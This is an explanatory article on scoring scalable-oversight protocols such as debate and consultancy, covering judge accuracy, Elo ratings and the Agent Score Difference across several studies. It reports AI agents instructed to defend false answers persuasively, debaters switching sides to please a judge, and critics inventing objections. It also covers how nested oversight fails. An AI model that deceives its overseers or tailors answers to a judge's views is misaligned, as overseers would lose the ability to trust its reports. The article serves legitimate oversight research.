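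Judge accuracy rises by 7 to 11 points in three of the five pairs and by about one point in the other two, the same split as for macro-F1. The two measures give different results when comparing the agent's solution alone with the solution plus the agent's defence. The next table uses the error counts for the Opus pair, whose agent solved about 60% of the puzzles.

| What the Opus 4.5 judge sees | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Accuracy |
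|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 65% | 40% | 63% |
| Solution and the agent's defence | 96% | 70% | 70% |
| Debate with a critic | 99% | 47% | 81% |

The agent's defence raised the judge's accuracy by seven points, but it raised approval of right and wrong solutions by about 30 points each. Accuracy improved because more of the solutions were right than wrong. The gap between the two approval rates, which is the agent's reward for being right, barely changed, and so did macro-F1, which works out at about 0.62 with and without the defence. With a critic, the gap doubled from about 26 points to 52.

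### What made the critic useful

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than a judge that saw only the problem and the solution, and in the weaker Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better. Models were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, so that advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help.

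Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. In the successful pairs, judges did so in 78–100% of cases, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and the weaker Qwen judge's fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. No human checked a sample of these ratings, so the large drops are more informative than the exact percentages.

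Two of the programming problems show the difference. The first asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The submitted program accepted totals as low as n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge wrote its own three-node test, found that the program failed it, and rejected the program.

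The second problem went to the gpt-oss pair. The correct output for an input of 0 is 1, but the program printed 4. The critic identified this case but misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrongly claimed that the code had a special rule for 0 and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Even in the five successful pairs, critics endorsed a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of all cases. Invented objections to correct solutions were rare on the puzzles, at under 2%, but reached 3% to 11% on programming problems. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of how a program runs can easily seem plausible to a judge who isn't running it.

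Debate's advantage also depends on how well the judge does without debate. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the agent's defence of its own work and to trace an example independently. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions for the main Qwen pair, consultancy improved by 8.2 points and debate by only 1.4, which halved debate's lead. Replacing the judge with a copy of the agent's model reduced the lead to 3.3 points under the original prompt. With both changes, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The gpt-oss judge did worse with the simpler prompt, so neither prompt suits every judge.

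Extra computing time doesn't explain the gain on programming problems, because adding a second consultant with its own solution didn't significantly improve the main Qwen judge and made the weaker one worse. There is less evidence for the two conditions. Both failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either would be enough alone, and no model was trained on the resulting labels.

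All these error counts also depend on a reliable answer key. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate raised the false-approval rate to 90%, from 30% when the judge saw only the solution. They traced the increase to faulty tasks and tests. One task was to generate a series of dates including both the start and end dates, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge approved them, but the approval counted as an error. A later review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

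### The case for accuracy

A protocol can also avoid rewarding falsehood and still be useless. Suppose the judge in the earlier example rejects all ten wrong answers but approves only nine of the ninety right ones. The agent still does better by being right, but the judge's accuracy is 19%, and the agent gets no reward for 81 correct answers. A training reward has to be right often enough for the agent to learn from it. Accuracy matters even more when an overseer wants to act on a verdict immediately. In that case, deferring to an agent with a good record may be the sensible choice.

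Reporting judge accuracy separately for the agent's right and wrong answers addresses much of the objection to the metric. An OpenTrust judge would score 100% on the right answers and 0% on the wrong ones, which would show that it always accepts the agent's answer. The split requires no new experiment, because the experimenter already has the answer key used to calculate accuracy.

This approach works less well as the agent improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to study. In the earlier example, the checking judge approved four of ten wrong answers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. When the experimenters told Claude 3.5 Sonnet the correct answer, it argued for that answer every time, so there were no wrong choices to study. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore have the agent argue for both answers to every question and compare its scores.

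## How are win rates and Elo ratings calculated, and what do they leave out?

Win rates and Elo ratings can be calculated without an answer key, as Khan and colleagues intended, because they depend only on which agent the judge believed. An answer key is needed to compare an agent's results on true and false answers.

### Running a match

A match takes two agents through a fixed set of N questions, each with two candidate answers, a₁ and a₂. Agent D₁ defends a₁ on every question, agent D₂ defends a₂, and judge J picks one of them. The win rate of D₁ is:

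ω₁(D₁, D₂, J) = (number of questions on which J picks a₁) / N

This figure depends on D₁'s luck as well as its skill, because some answers are easier to defend than others. To correct for this, the experimenter runs the match again with the answers swapped and averages the two results. Suppose D₁ wins 70% of contests in the first pass and 46% after the swap. Its average win rate is 58%, so it is the more persuasive agent, though by much less than the first pass suggested. Each agent defends every answer once, so the experimenter doesn't need to know which answers are true.

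Speaking order needs a separate correction. With simultaneous turns, the experimenter can show the judge each debate again in the opposite order, but reversing a sequential debate would make it incoherent. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran both formats with four debaters and alternated which agent opened the sequential debates. Each pairing had 290 debates, so an unbiased judge would pick the second speaker about 145 times. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

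Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats, but they compared judge accuracy. If the correct answer is equally likely to come first or second, a judge who leans towards the second speaker favours the correct answer about as often as the wrong one. This bias can therefore distort win rates while barely changing accuracy.

When an agent debates a copy of itself and the two swap sides, its expected win rate is 50% however skilled it is. Experimenters therefore need cross-play, where different agents debate each other. A consultant has no opponent, so its win rate is how often the judge agrees with it, averaged over cases where it is assigned the true answer and cases where it is assigned a false one.

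### From matches to ratings

With more than two agents, the experimenter has to decide who plays whom. In a round-robin, every pair meets, which takes n(n − 1)/2 matches for n agents. That was six matches for Carro and colleagues' four debaters, and would have been 190 for Khan and colleagues' 20.

Khan and colleagues used a Swiss tournament instead. They ranked the 20 debaters by their results in smaller trials, then paired neighbours in the ranking. The winner of each match earned a point, and each later round paired debaters with similar totals who had not yet met. The usual formula gives five rounds, but the team stopped after four to save money, judging that the ratings were already representative. The tournament therefore had 40 matches on 291 questions each, and every debater faced four of its 19 possible opponents.

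The Elo formula, which comes from chess, turns the gap between two ratings into a predicted win rate. If D₁ has rating E₁ and D₂ has rating E₂, the predicted win rate of D₁ is:

ω̄₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and the expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 0.562), or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.316), or 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Across three model judges, Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debater had a rating of 141 when it could choose the best of 16 draft arguments, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same aid had −60. With that gap of 201 points, GPT-4-Turbo would be expected to win about 76% of their debates.

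No set of ratings reproduces every observed win rate exactly, so Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. They repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data to estimate the uncertainty. TrueSkill, another rating system, produced the same ranking.

The formula uses only the difference E₂ − E₁, so adding 1,000 points to every rating wouldn't change its predictions. Experimenters therefore have to choose a zero point. Khan and colleagues set the rating of Claude 2.1 without any aids to zero, while Carro and colleagues' ratings average zero. As a result, a rating of 110 in one study can't be compared with a rating of 110 in the other.

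Kenton and colleagues used a different scale, dividing rating differences by 500 instead of 400. In their study, a 200-point lead means a predicted win rate of 72%, and a 76% win rate requires a 250-point lead. They also fitted the ratings by maximising a likelihood instead of minimising squared error, because this worked better with few games.

In their simultaneous debates, Carro and colleagues rated OpenAI's o3 at 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 at 12.9, GPT-4o at −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at −88.3. The table compares the win rates these ratings predict with the observed rates, to show how well a single number per model can summarise a small tournament.

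| Pairing (win rate of the first agent) | Rating gap | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 199 | 76% | 80% |
| o3 against GPT-4o | 146 | 70% | 69% |
| o3 against Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 64% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 101 | 64% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-4o | 48 | 57% | 56% |
| GPT-4o against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53 | 58% | 56% |

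The predictions are within about four points of the results. The formula would fit poorly if skill depended on the opponent. For example, if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 70% of the time, all three would get the same rating, and the formula would predict 50% for every match.

### What a high rating rewards

Khan and colleagues recommend optimizing debaters for Elo rating, even though judge accuracy is the eventual goal, because models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend a false answer. If a debater always concedes on the false side, the judge's task is trivial, and accuracy in self-play can rise to 100%. Yet the protocol would be useless on a question where the debater can't identify the correct answer either, because nothing would prompt the side defending the false answer to concede. Elo ratings reveal this failure because a debater that loses every contest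 on the false side can't have an average win rate above 50%, even if it wins every contest on the true side.

The main objection to using a rating as evidence of honesty comes from the same arithmetic. An agent gets a low rating if it refuses to argue for falsehoods and a higher one if it learns to argue for them well.

Suppose two agents, P and Q, each play a match against the same opponent. P wins 80% of contests when it defends the true answer and 80% when it defends the false one. Q wins 95% and 65%. Both average 80%, which puts them 241 Elo points above the opponent. But the judge in P's match is right only half the time, because P wins equally often with true and false answers. The judge in Q's match is right 95% of the time when Q defends the truth and 35% when it doesn't, or 65% overall. Q wins 30 percentage points more often by defending the truth, while P gains nothing by doing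 so. The win rate averages each agent's results on the two sides, so it doesn't show this difference.

### Splitting each agent in two

If the experimenter has an answer key, the ratings can show that difference. Khan and colleagues treated each debater as two players, one that always defends the true answer and one that always defends the false one. They call the ratings of these players the correct rating, Eᶜ, and the incorrect rating, Eᴵ. When D₁ defends the true answer against D₂, the predicted win rate is:

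ω_C(D₁, D₂, J) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ᴵ − E₁ᶜ)/400))

If D₁ has a correct rating of 150 and D₂ has an incorrect rating of −50, D₁ should beat D₂ in 76% of the contests where D₁ argues for the correct answer. The gap between an agent's two ratings, Eᶜ − Eᴵ, is its honest advantage in Elo points. Kenton and colleagues fitted ratings in the same way, treating five debaters as ten players. Both teams used these gaps to test whether more persuasive debaters have a larger honest advantage.

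Estimating one agent's advantage this way takes at least three debaters. In a match between X and Y, each agent's correct player meets only the other's incorrect player. If the true side wins 80% of the time whichever agent defends it, the honest advantages of X and Y add up to 482 Elo points, but the split could be 241 each or 400 and 82. Matches of both agents against a third debater determine the split, provided that the Elo formula describes all the matches well. Self-play avoids this calculation because the agent's correct player faces its own incorrect player.

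The split loses Elo's main advantage, which is that it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. An overseer could calculate the split only on questions with known answers and hope that the result holds for other questions.

### The same debaters before different judges

A rating measures how persuasive an agent is to a particular judge. Khan and colleagues ran their tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, then gave the same transcripts to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table shows three of the 40 matches. "Best of 16" means the debater drafted 16 arguments and GPT-4-Turbo selected the most persuasive. "Critiques" means the debater also revised its argument in response to a critic.

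| Match (win rate of the first agent) | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16, against GPT-3.5-Turbo without aids | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32, against GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 8 | 81.9% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 4, against Claude 2.1, best of 4 with critiques | 53.4% | 52.5% | 48.1% |

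In the first match, choosing among 16 drafts adds 214 Elo points when GPT-4-Turbo judges but only 102 when GPT-3.5-Turbo does, even though both judges read the same debates. In the third match, which side narrowly wins depends on the judge.

The gaps may be larger under GPT-4-Turbo for two reasons. Khan and colleagues found that stronger judges spread the ratings more widely, because they distinguish better between good and bad arguments. GPT-4-Turbo had also selected the drafts, so these debaters' arguments already matched its preferences. Claude 2.1 with the best of 16 drafts ranked fourth when GPT-4-Turbo judged, seventh when Claude 2.1 itself judged and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Khan and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the model that picked the drafts and the model that judged the debates.

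This ranking also counts against the idea that judges simply favour their own model, and Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign of such favouritism. Kenton and colleagues, however, speculated that a judge may prefer text from its own model family, because their two Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its general abilities would suggest. They didn't test this by calculating Elo ratings with a judge from another family, and GPT-3.5 may simply have been a poor debater.

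Ratings can also depend on features that have little to do with the quality of an argument. When Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, ratings rose with length. They therefore rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, to limit the effect of length on ratings.

People may rank debaters differently than any of these models do. Khan and colleagues tested Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo in a further experiment with 519 human verdicts. The two had very similar results with human judges, although their ratings from model judges were 139 points apart (79 for Claude 2.1 and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo). Khan and colleagues concluded that humans and language models differ in what persuades them. The evidence is indirect, because the two agents did not debate each other before the human judges.

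### Rating the overseer as well

In these tournaments, only the agents have ratings. The judge decides the games but doesn't play in them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between the overseer and the system it oversees, and gives each an Elo score specific to that game.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" assumes that a player's Elo rating in an oversight game depends on its general capability, which has its own Elo scale. The game rating stays flat while a model is too weak to play competently, rises linearly as general capability increases, and flattens again once the model plays as well as the game allows. The slope of the rise determines how much a general advantage matters. If each point of general Elo added half a point of game Elo, a general lead of 400 points would become a game lead of 200. The weaker overseer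 would then win 24% of contests, instead of the 9% it would win if the whole lead carried over.

Engels and colleagues checked the model on a version of Nim, a simple mathematical game, then fitted it to four oversight games. They used the results to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. For a general Elo gap of 400 points, the calculated success rate of nested oversight was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

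Debate did much better than the other three games, but it still failed almost half the time, and success rates fell further for stronger systems. These rates are calculated from fitted curves, so they depend on the curves also fitting models beyond those tested.

### Arguing against one's own stated view

Correct and incorrect ratings compare an agent's results when it defends the answer marked correct in the key with its results when it defends an incorrect one. But the agent may disagree with the key, and a sincerely mistaken debater could defend a false answer with as much conviction as its opponent defends the true one. Carro and colleagues therefore split each debater's results by whether it was arguing for the view it had stated beforehand.

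They began with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications she doesn't have. They asked the four debaters each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then rephrased the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. Every pair of debaters argued both sides of each question over three rounds, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

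All four debaters had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their stated view than when they argued against it. Carro and colleagues say this supports Irving and colleagues' claim about lying and refuting lies. But the judge's prior beliefs could also explain the result, and Carro and colleagues suggest that these beliefs played a substantial role. The judge tended to choose the same answer to a question whoever defended it. In simultaneous debates, an average of 84.5% of the verdicts on a question went to one side, where 50% would be an even split.

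The debaters also tended to prioritize the same moral norms, and a judge trained in a similar way may well have shared their views. If so, a debater arguing for its stated view was usually also arguing for the judge's. Swapping the answers removes this advantage from the overall ratings, because each debater defends both sides, but not from the split ratings, which separate the two sides again. Measuring the judge's beliefs in advance would help distinguish the two explanations, but Carro and colleagues left that to future work.

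A second test fits the judge's-opinion explanation. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments, one for and one against the stated view of the model that wrote both, without knowing which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's view as more relevant, clearer and better supported. That side won debates less often, so the debate judge may have decided partly on something other than argument quality. Carro and colleagues suggest instead that arguing against a belief takes more effort and produces more elaborate text, as lying does in people, though they doubt that this comparison with people applies to AI. GPT-5-chat's preferences may also differ from the debate judge's.

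Debaters that could choose their side often abandoned their stated view to please the judge. Before some debates, the experimenters described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the debater. For example, a debater that had put duty above retribution was told that the judge was vindictive. Debaters switched sides much more often with such a description than without one. An agent that picks its side this way could raise its win rate by predicting the judge's opinions, without getting better at finding or defending the truth.

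These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judge was right or whether the debaters' beliefs were true. It does show that an overall rating can hide how much less convincing a model is when it argues against its stated view. In the sequential debates, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly identical ratings when each argued for its stated view. Overall, o3 had 107.6 points and Claude 6.0, mostly because Claude's rating fell much further when it argued against its stated view.

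## What does the Agent Score Difference measure, and what did its first test find?

An overall win rate mixes an agent's results on true and false answers, and separating them with Elo ratings requires several debaters and a fitted curve. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed a more direct measure, the Agent Score Difference (ASD), which works for any protocol that ends with the judge giving a probability, whether or not the agent has an opponent. They wanted this generality because they thought earlier experiments, particularly those on debate, did not carry over to other protocols.

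### Two runs and a subtraction

The experimenter runs the protocol twice on a question with one true and one false candidate answer. In one run, the agent defends the true answer, and the judge ends by giving that answer a probability t. In the other run, the same agent defends the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability f. The agent's score in each run is the natural logarithm of the probability for the answer it defended, so:

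ASD = ln t − ln f

In the paper's example, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the agent defends it (t), and gives the false answer 0.6 when the agent defends that instead (f). These probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. The agent scores −0.22 for defending the truth and −0.51 for defending the falsehood, which gives an ASD of 0.29. The agent does deceive the judge in the second run, where the true answer gets only 0.4, but the ASD is still positive because the agent would have scored higher by defending the truth.

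If the ASD is negative, the agent scores higher by lying. If it is zero, as under OpenTrust, the agent has no reason to prefer either side.

The subtraction shows how much the agent gains by defending the true answer. If the agent does so on a share h of questions like this one, its average score is h × ln t + (1 − h) × ln f. Raising h by one percentage point therefore raises the average by 0.01 × ASD. Unlike judge accuracy, the ASD doesn't depend on h.

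Because the ASD uses logarithms, it depends only on the ratio of t to f. A judge who gives the agent's answer 0.9 when it is true and 0.45 when it is false produces an ASD of 0.69. A judge who gives it 0.02 and 0.01 produces the same ASD, despite almost completely disbelieving the agent in both cases. A high ASD therefore doesn't guarantee useful verdicts, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also report how well the judge does.

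### From a reward to a chance of honesty

An agent that always took the better-paid side would be honest whenever the ASD was positive, however small. Real training is less exact, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues assume that the agent becomes gradually more likely to argue honestly as the ASD rises:

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−ASD/T))

The temperature T sets how weakly the agent responds to a difference in score. At a very high temperature, the agent picks a side almost at random, while near zero it nearly always picks the side with the higher score. With the example's ASD of 0.29, the agent argues honestly 57% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 95% of the time at 0.1.

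This chance of honesty supplies the weights for two averages. One is the Expected Agent Score (EAS), the measure of persuasive skill. The other, the Expected Judge Score, averages the judge's own score, which depends on the probability it gave to the true answer. That probability is t when the agent is honest and 1 − f when it isn't:

EAS = h × ln t + (1 − h) × ln f

Expected Judge Score = h × ln t + (1 − h) × ln(1 − f)

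The table works these out for t = 0.8 and f = 0.6.

| How the agent picks its side | Chance of honesty | ASD | EAS | Expected Judge Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 0.29 | −0.37 | −0.57 |
| Temperature 1 | 57% | 0.29 | −0.35 | −0.52 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 95% | 0.29 | −0.24 | −0.26 |

Every row has the same judge, reacting the same way to each argument. Its expected score improves down the table only because the agent lies to it less often. A protocol's Expected Judge Score therefore depends partly on an assumption about how the agent would respond to the reward, and the experiment didn't measure that response. All the published scores use a temperature of 1.

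### Two readings of the Brier version

The experiment used Brier scores instead of logarithms. A footnote in the paper gives the Brier version of ASD, which can be calculated in two ways.

Read literally, the footnote makes the ASD equal to 2(t − f). But the definition of ASD as a difference between two scores suggests scoring each run separately. If the judge gives the defended answer a probability q, the agent's negative Brier score, summed over both answers, is −2(1 − q)². Subtracting the score for the false side from the score for the true side gives:

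ASD = 2(1 − f)² − 2(1 − t)² = 2(t − f)(2 − t − f)

The two formulas give the same result when t and f add up to 1, or when t equals f, in which case both formulas give zero. Otherwise their results can differ widely, as the next table shows.

| t | f | Log ASD | Brier ASD, each run scored separately | Brier ASD, footnote read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
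| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The last row describes a trusting judge, who strongly believes the agent whichever side it argues. Under the literal formula, the ten-point gap between 0.95 and 0.85 counts as much as the one between 0.55 and 0.45. When each run has its own score, the first gap counts a fifth as much as the second, because the Brier penalty changes little near certainty.

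For an unaided judge, t and f always add up to 1, because no agent speaks and the judge gives a single verdict. They also add up to 1 in a simultaneous debate between two copies of one model, because the agent's two roles are the two sides of the same debate. The choice of formula therefore doesn't affect the results for those protocols. It can affect them substantially in consultancy, where the judge hears a different conversation in each run. For example, an ASD of 0.35 means a gap of 0.175 between t and f under the literal formula. If each run has its own score and the judge gives a truthful consultant 0.9, the same ASD means an f of about 0.57 and a gap of 0.33.

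The Brier ASD can't exceed 2 under either formula, and it reaches 2 when the judge is always certain of the truth. At a temperature of 1, an ASD of 2 gives an 88% chance of honesty, so the model predicts that an agent facing a perfect judge would still lie on 12% of questions. The percentages are therefore better for comparing protocols than for forecasting behaviour.

### The first test

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues presented the benchmark at Bi-Align, a workshop at the ICLR 2025 machine-learning conference, together with SOlib, a Python package for running it. In SOlib, a protocol is a procedure that takes an agent, a question and the answer to defend, and returns the judge's probability. Researchers can test a new protocol by writing such a procedure, which the package can then score like the others.

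The demonstration used 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the wrong answers by listing mistakes that an AI might plausibly make, drafting at least three solutions, criticising them and choosing the best. Because some agents would have calculators, Claude was instructed to misunderstand the problem rather than make arithmetic errors. For example, a solution might take "4 more than last time" to mean that last time's number was 4 higher. Claude was also instructed to remove differences in style that could give the wrong answer away.

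The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, with a basic prompt and no tools. The five agent set-ups were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one, because its tool calls were unreliable. All of these models date from 2024. The test paired stronger agents with a weaker judge, following Kenton and colleagues, though cost and available research credits also influenced the choice.

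Debate and consultancy each had four versions, and one-sided argument had one. Debates were simultaneous or sequential, with two or four turns. In consultancy, either the consultant or the questioner spoke first, also over two or four turns. Higher values are better in both columns of the table.

| Protocol | ASD | Expected Judge Score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | −0.158 to −0.142 |
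| Unaided judge | 1.235 | −0.238 |
| One-sided argument | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.629 to −0.545 |

Every version of debate had a higher ASD than every other protocol. The number of turns made almost no difference. Going from two turns to four raised the ASD by 0.04 in simultaneous debate and lowered it by 0.02 in sequential debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest retesting this on harder problems, where a long exchange might uncover more.

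### How much debate added

Most of the incentive indicated by an ASD of 1.4 was there without any debate. The unaided judge had an ASD of 1.235 because it could recognise the right answer to a school mathematics problem by itself, so an agent that simply submitted an answer to this judge would already score better by being right. Debate added between 0.13 and 0.19.

For the unaided judge and simultaneous debate, the ASD converts directly into p, the judge's average probability on the true answer, because t is p, f is 1 − p, and the Brier ASD is 4p − 2. The average is 0.81 for the unaided judge and 0.85 and 0.86 for the two simultaneous debates. Debate therefore raised the average by four or five percentage points. If every question had the average ASD, the chance of honesty at a temperature of 1 would rise from 77% to about 80%.

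The improvement looks larger in the Expected Judge Score. The judge's average Brier penalty fell from 0.238 to between 0.142 and 0.158, a reduction of 34% to 40%. Confident mistakes receive a much larger Brier penalty than hesitant ones, so debate may have helped mainly by making the judge less sure of some wrong answers. The published averages can't confirm this because they don't show individual verdicts.

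They do allow a rough estimate of the noise. An average probability of 0.81 and an average penalty of 0.238 together imply that the unaided judge's probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.29 across questions. With 100 questions, the average has a standard error of about 0.03, and debate's lead was only 0.04 to 0.05. The lead could be less uncertain than this suggests, because debate used the same questions and difficult ones would lower both averages. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call their results preliminary and recommend more questions to increase statistical significance.

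The unaided baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. The prompt asked the judge only for the letter of its chosen answer, so it couldn't work through the problem in writing. In a debate, the judge could read the agents' reasoning before choosing. Some of debate's small lead could therefore come from having any written working to read, and a judge that did its own calculations first might have done as well without a debate. This concern applies only to problems the judge can solve, since working in writing would help much less on a question about a hidden story.

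### The surprising gap between two one-sided protocols

ASD was almost the same whether the judge heard a one-sided argument or decided unaided, because the agent gained about as much from being right in both cases. ASD alone therefore didn't show that one-sided argument made the judge's expected score clearly worse. The score fell because the judge heard persuasive cases for false answers, with nobody to contest them.

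Consultancy did far worse on both measures. In all four versions, the judge's Brier score was below −0.5, the score for answering 50% to every question. At the assumed rate of dishonesty, the judge would have done better to ignore the consultant and give that answer every time.

The ASD was about 0.9 lower for consultancy than for one-sided argument. Consultancy differs mainly in letting the judge's side ask questions, which should help it expose a false answer, but the questions may also have given the consultant more chances to persuade. GPT-4o-mini may not have known what to ask, and every reply came from an agent whose only goal was to convince it.

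The prompts are another possible explanation. Agents in one-sided argument received the same instructions as debaters, including a warning that an opponent would argue for the other answer, although they had none. An agent that expects a rebuttal might argue more carefully or avoid claims that are easy to disprove. The consultants' prompt didn't mention an opponent and told them it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. Running one-sided argument with the consultants' prompt would separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the instructions.

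Until someone does, debate's lead of more than 1.0 over consultancy is a poor estimate of what a second agent contributes. Its lead over one-sided argument, where the agents get the same prompt as in debate, is much smaller, at 0.14 to 0.19. The uncertainty about the Brier formula affects both comparisons, but not the one between simultaneous debate and the unaided judge.

### Does a more persuasive agent gain more from honesty?

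Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also asked whether the reward for honesty grows as agents become more capable. For each protocol, they plotted every agent set-up's ASD against its EAS and fitted a line. They concluded that debate makes truthfulness increasingly attractive but consultancy doesn't. In the plot's caption, they attribute the trend to more capable judges, but GPT-4o-mini was the judge throughout, and the points represent different agents.

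A positive slope means that agents with a higher EAS also had a higher ASD.

| Protocol | Version | Slope of ASD against EAS |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Simultaneous, 2 turns | 0.67 |
| Debate | Simultaneous, 4 turns | 1.59 |
| Debate | Sequential, 2 turns | 1.96 |
| Debate | Sequential, 4 turns | 1.13 |
| Consultancy | Questioner starts, 2 turns | −1.71 |
| Consultancy | Questioner starts, 4 turns | −7.16 |
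| Consultancy | Consultant starts, 2 turns | 6.82 |
| Consultancy | Consultant starts, 4 turns | 1.87 |
| One-sided argument | Single version | 12.06 |

All four debate slopes are positive, while the consultancy slopes differ in sign. The steepest slope is for one-sided argument, at about six times the steepest debate slope. That slope is probably so steep because five agents are too few for a reliable line, not because one-sided argument increasingly rewards honesty. When the agents' EAS values are close together, a small change in one agent's ASD can change the slope sharply.

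The test itself also has a problem for simultaneous debate in self-play. The following calculation uses the paper's definitions but is not from the paper. The judge gives one probability p to the true answer, and ASD and EAS are both functions of p, so they are not independent measurements of honesty and persuasiveness. The next table gives Brier scores for three values of p.

| p | Score for defending the truth | Score for defending the falsehood | ASD | EAS at temperature 1 | EAS with random roles |
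|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.18 | −0.98 | 0.80 | −0.43 | −0.58 |
| 0.8 | −0.08 | −1.28 | 1.20 | −0.36 | −0.68 |
| 0.9 | −0.02 | −1.62 | 1.60 | −0.29 | −0.82 |

As p rises, so do the ASD and, at a temperature of 1, the EAS. The assumed agent shifts towards the honest side as that side's score rises, which raises the agent's average score. Any change that helps the judge find the truth therefore also raises "persuasiveness", even if neither debater has become better at persuading.

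If the experimenter assigns the roles at random, the same verdicts produce the opposite trend. The dishonest side loses more than the honest side gains, so the average falls as the ASD rises. So whether agents with a higher EAS appear to benefit more from honesty depends on how the experimenter weights the two sides.

The logarithmic version shows what EAS measures in this case. At a temperature of 1, the agent's chance of honesty equals p, and its EAS is:

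EAS = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is the negative of the entropy of the judge's verdict, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is lowest when the judge is at 50% and rises as the judge becomes more certain of either answer. A judge who assigns the true answer a probability of 0.9 produces the same EAS as one who assigns it 0.1. A high EAS in self-play therefore shows that the judge is confident, but not whether the agent could persuade the judge against a different opponent.

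The built-in link doesn't fully account for the published slopes. At a p of about 0.85, the Brier formulas for a single question imply a slope of nearly 6, but the two simultaneous debates had slopes of 0.67 and 1.59. Averaging over different questions may explain some of the difference. When the judge leans towards the false answer, greater confidence in that answer raises the EAS but lowers the ASD, so a few such questions can flatten the overall trend. In sequential debate, the link is weaker because the agent plays its two roles in separate debates with different speaking orders.

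One-sided protocols don't have this problem, because t and f can move separately. Suppose a consultant becomes more persuasive, and the judge's confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.9 when the consultant defends the truth and from 0.6 to 0.85 when it defends the falsehood. In logarithms, the consultant's EAS rises from −0.35 to −0.13 while its ASD falls from 0.29 to 0.06. The test can therefore detect when greater skill helps a consultant more in defending falsehoods than in defending the truth. But with five agents and slopes that range from −7.16 to 6.82, the results don't establish whether this happened.

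A better test for debate would measure persuasiveness separately, for example through an agent's win rate against other models, and compare it with the ASD from self-play. Khan and colleagues' tournaments provide that kind of rating.

### Limits of the experiment

The agents lied only when instructed to, and the debaters' prompt asked them to look for a plausible interpretation of the question that would make their answer right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that this simulated dishonesty may differ from the behaviour of a model that has learned to deceive for its own ends. If the simulated dishonesty is less convincing, the measured ASD is too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the wrong solutions, was also used in two of the five set-ups, and this may have made those solutions easier for it to defend.

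Like the split Elo ratings, ASD requires questions with labelled answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the framework could extend beyond two answers by giving each possible answer or action a value, such as a quality rating. The labels would then be numbers instead of "true" and "false", but someone would still have to supply them.

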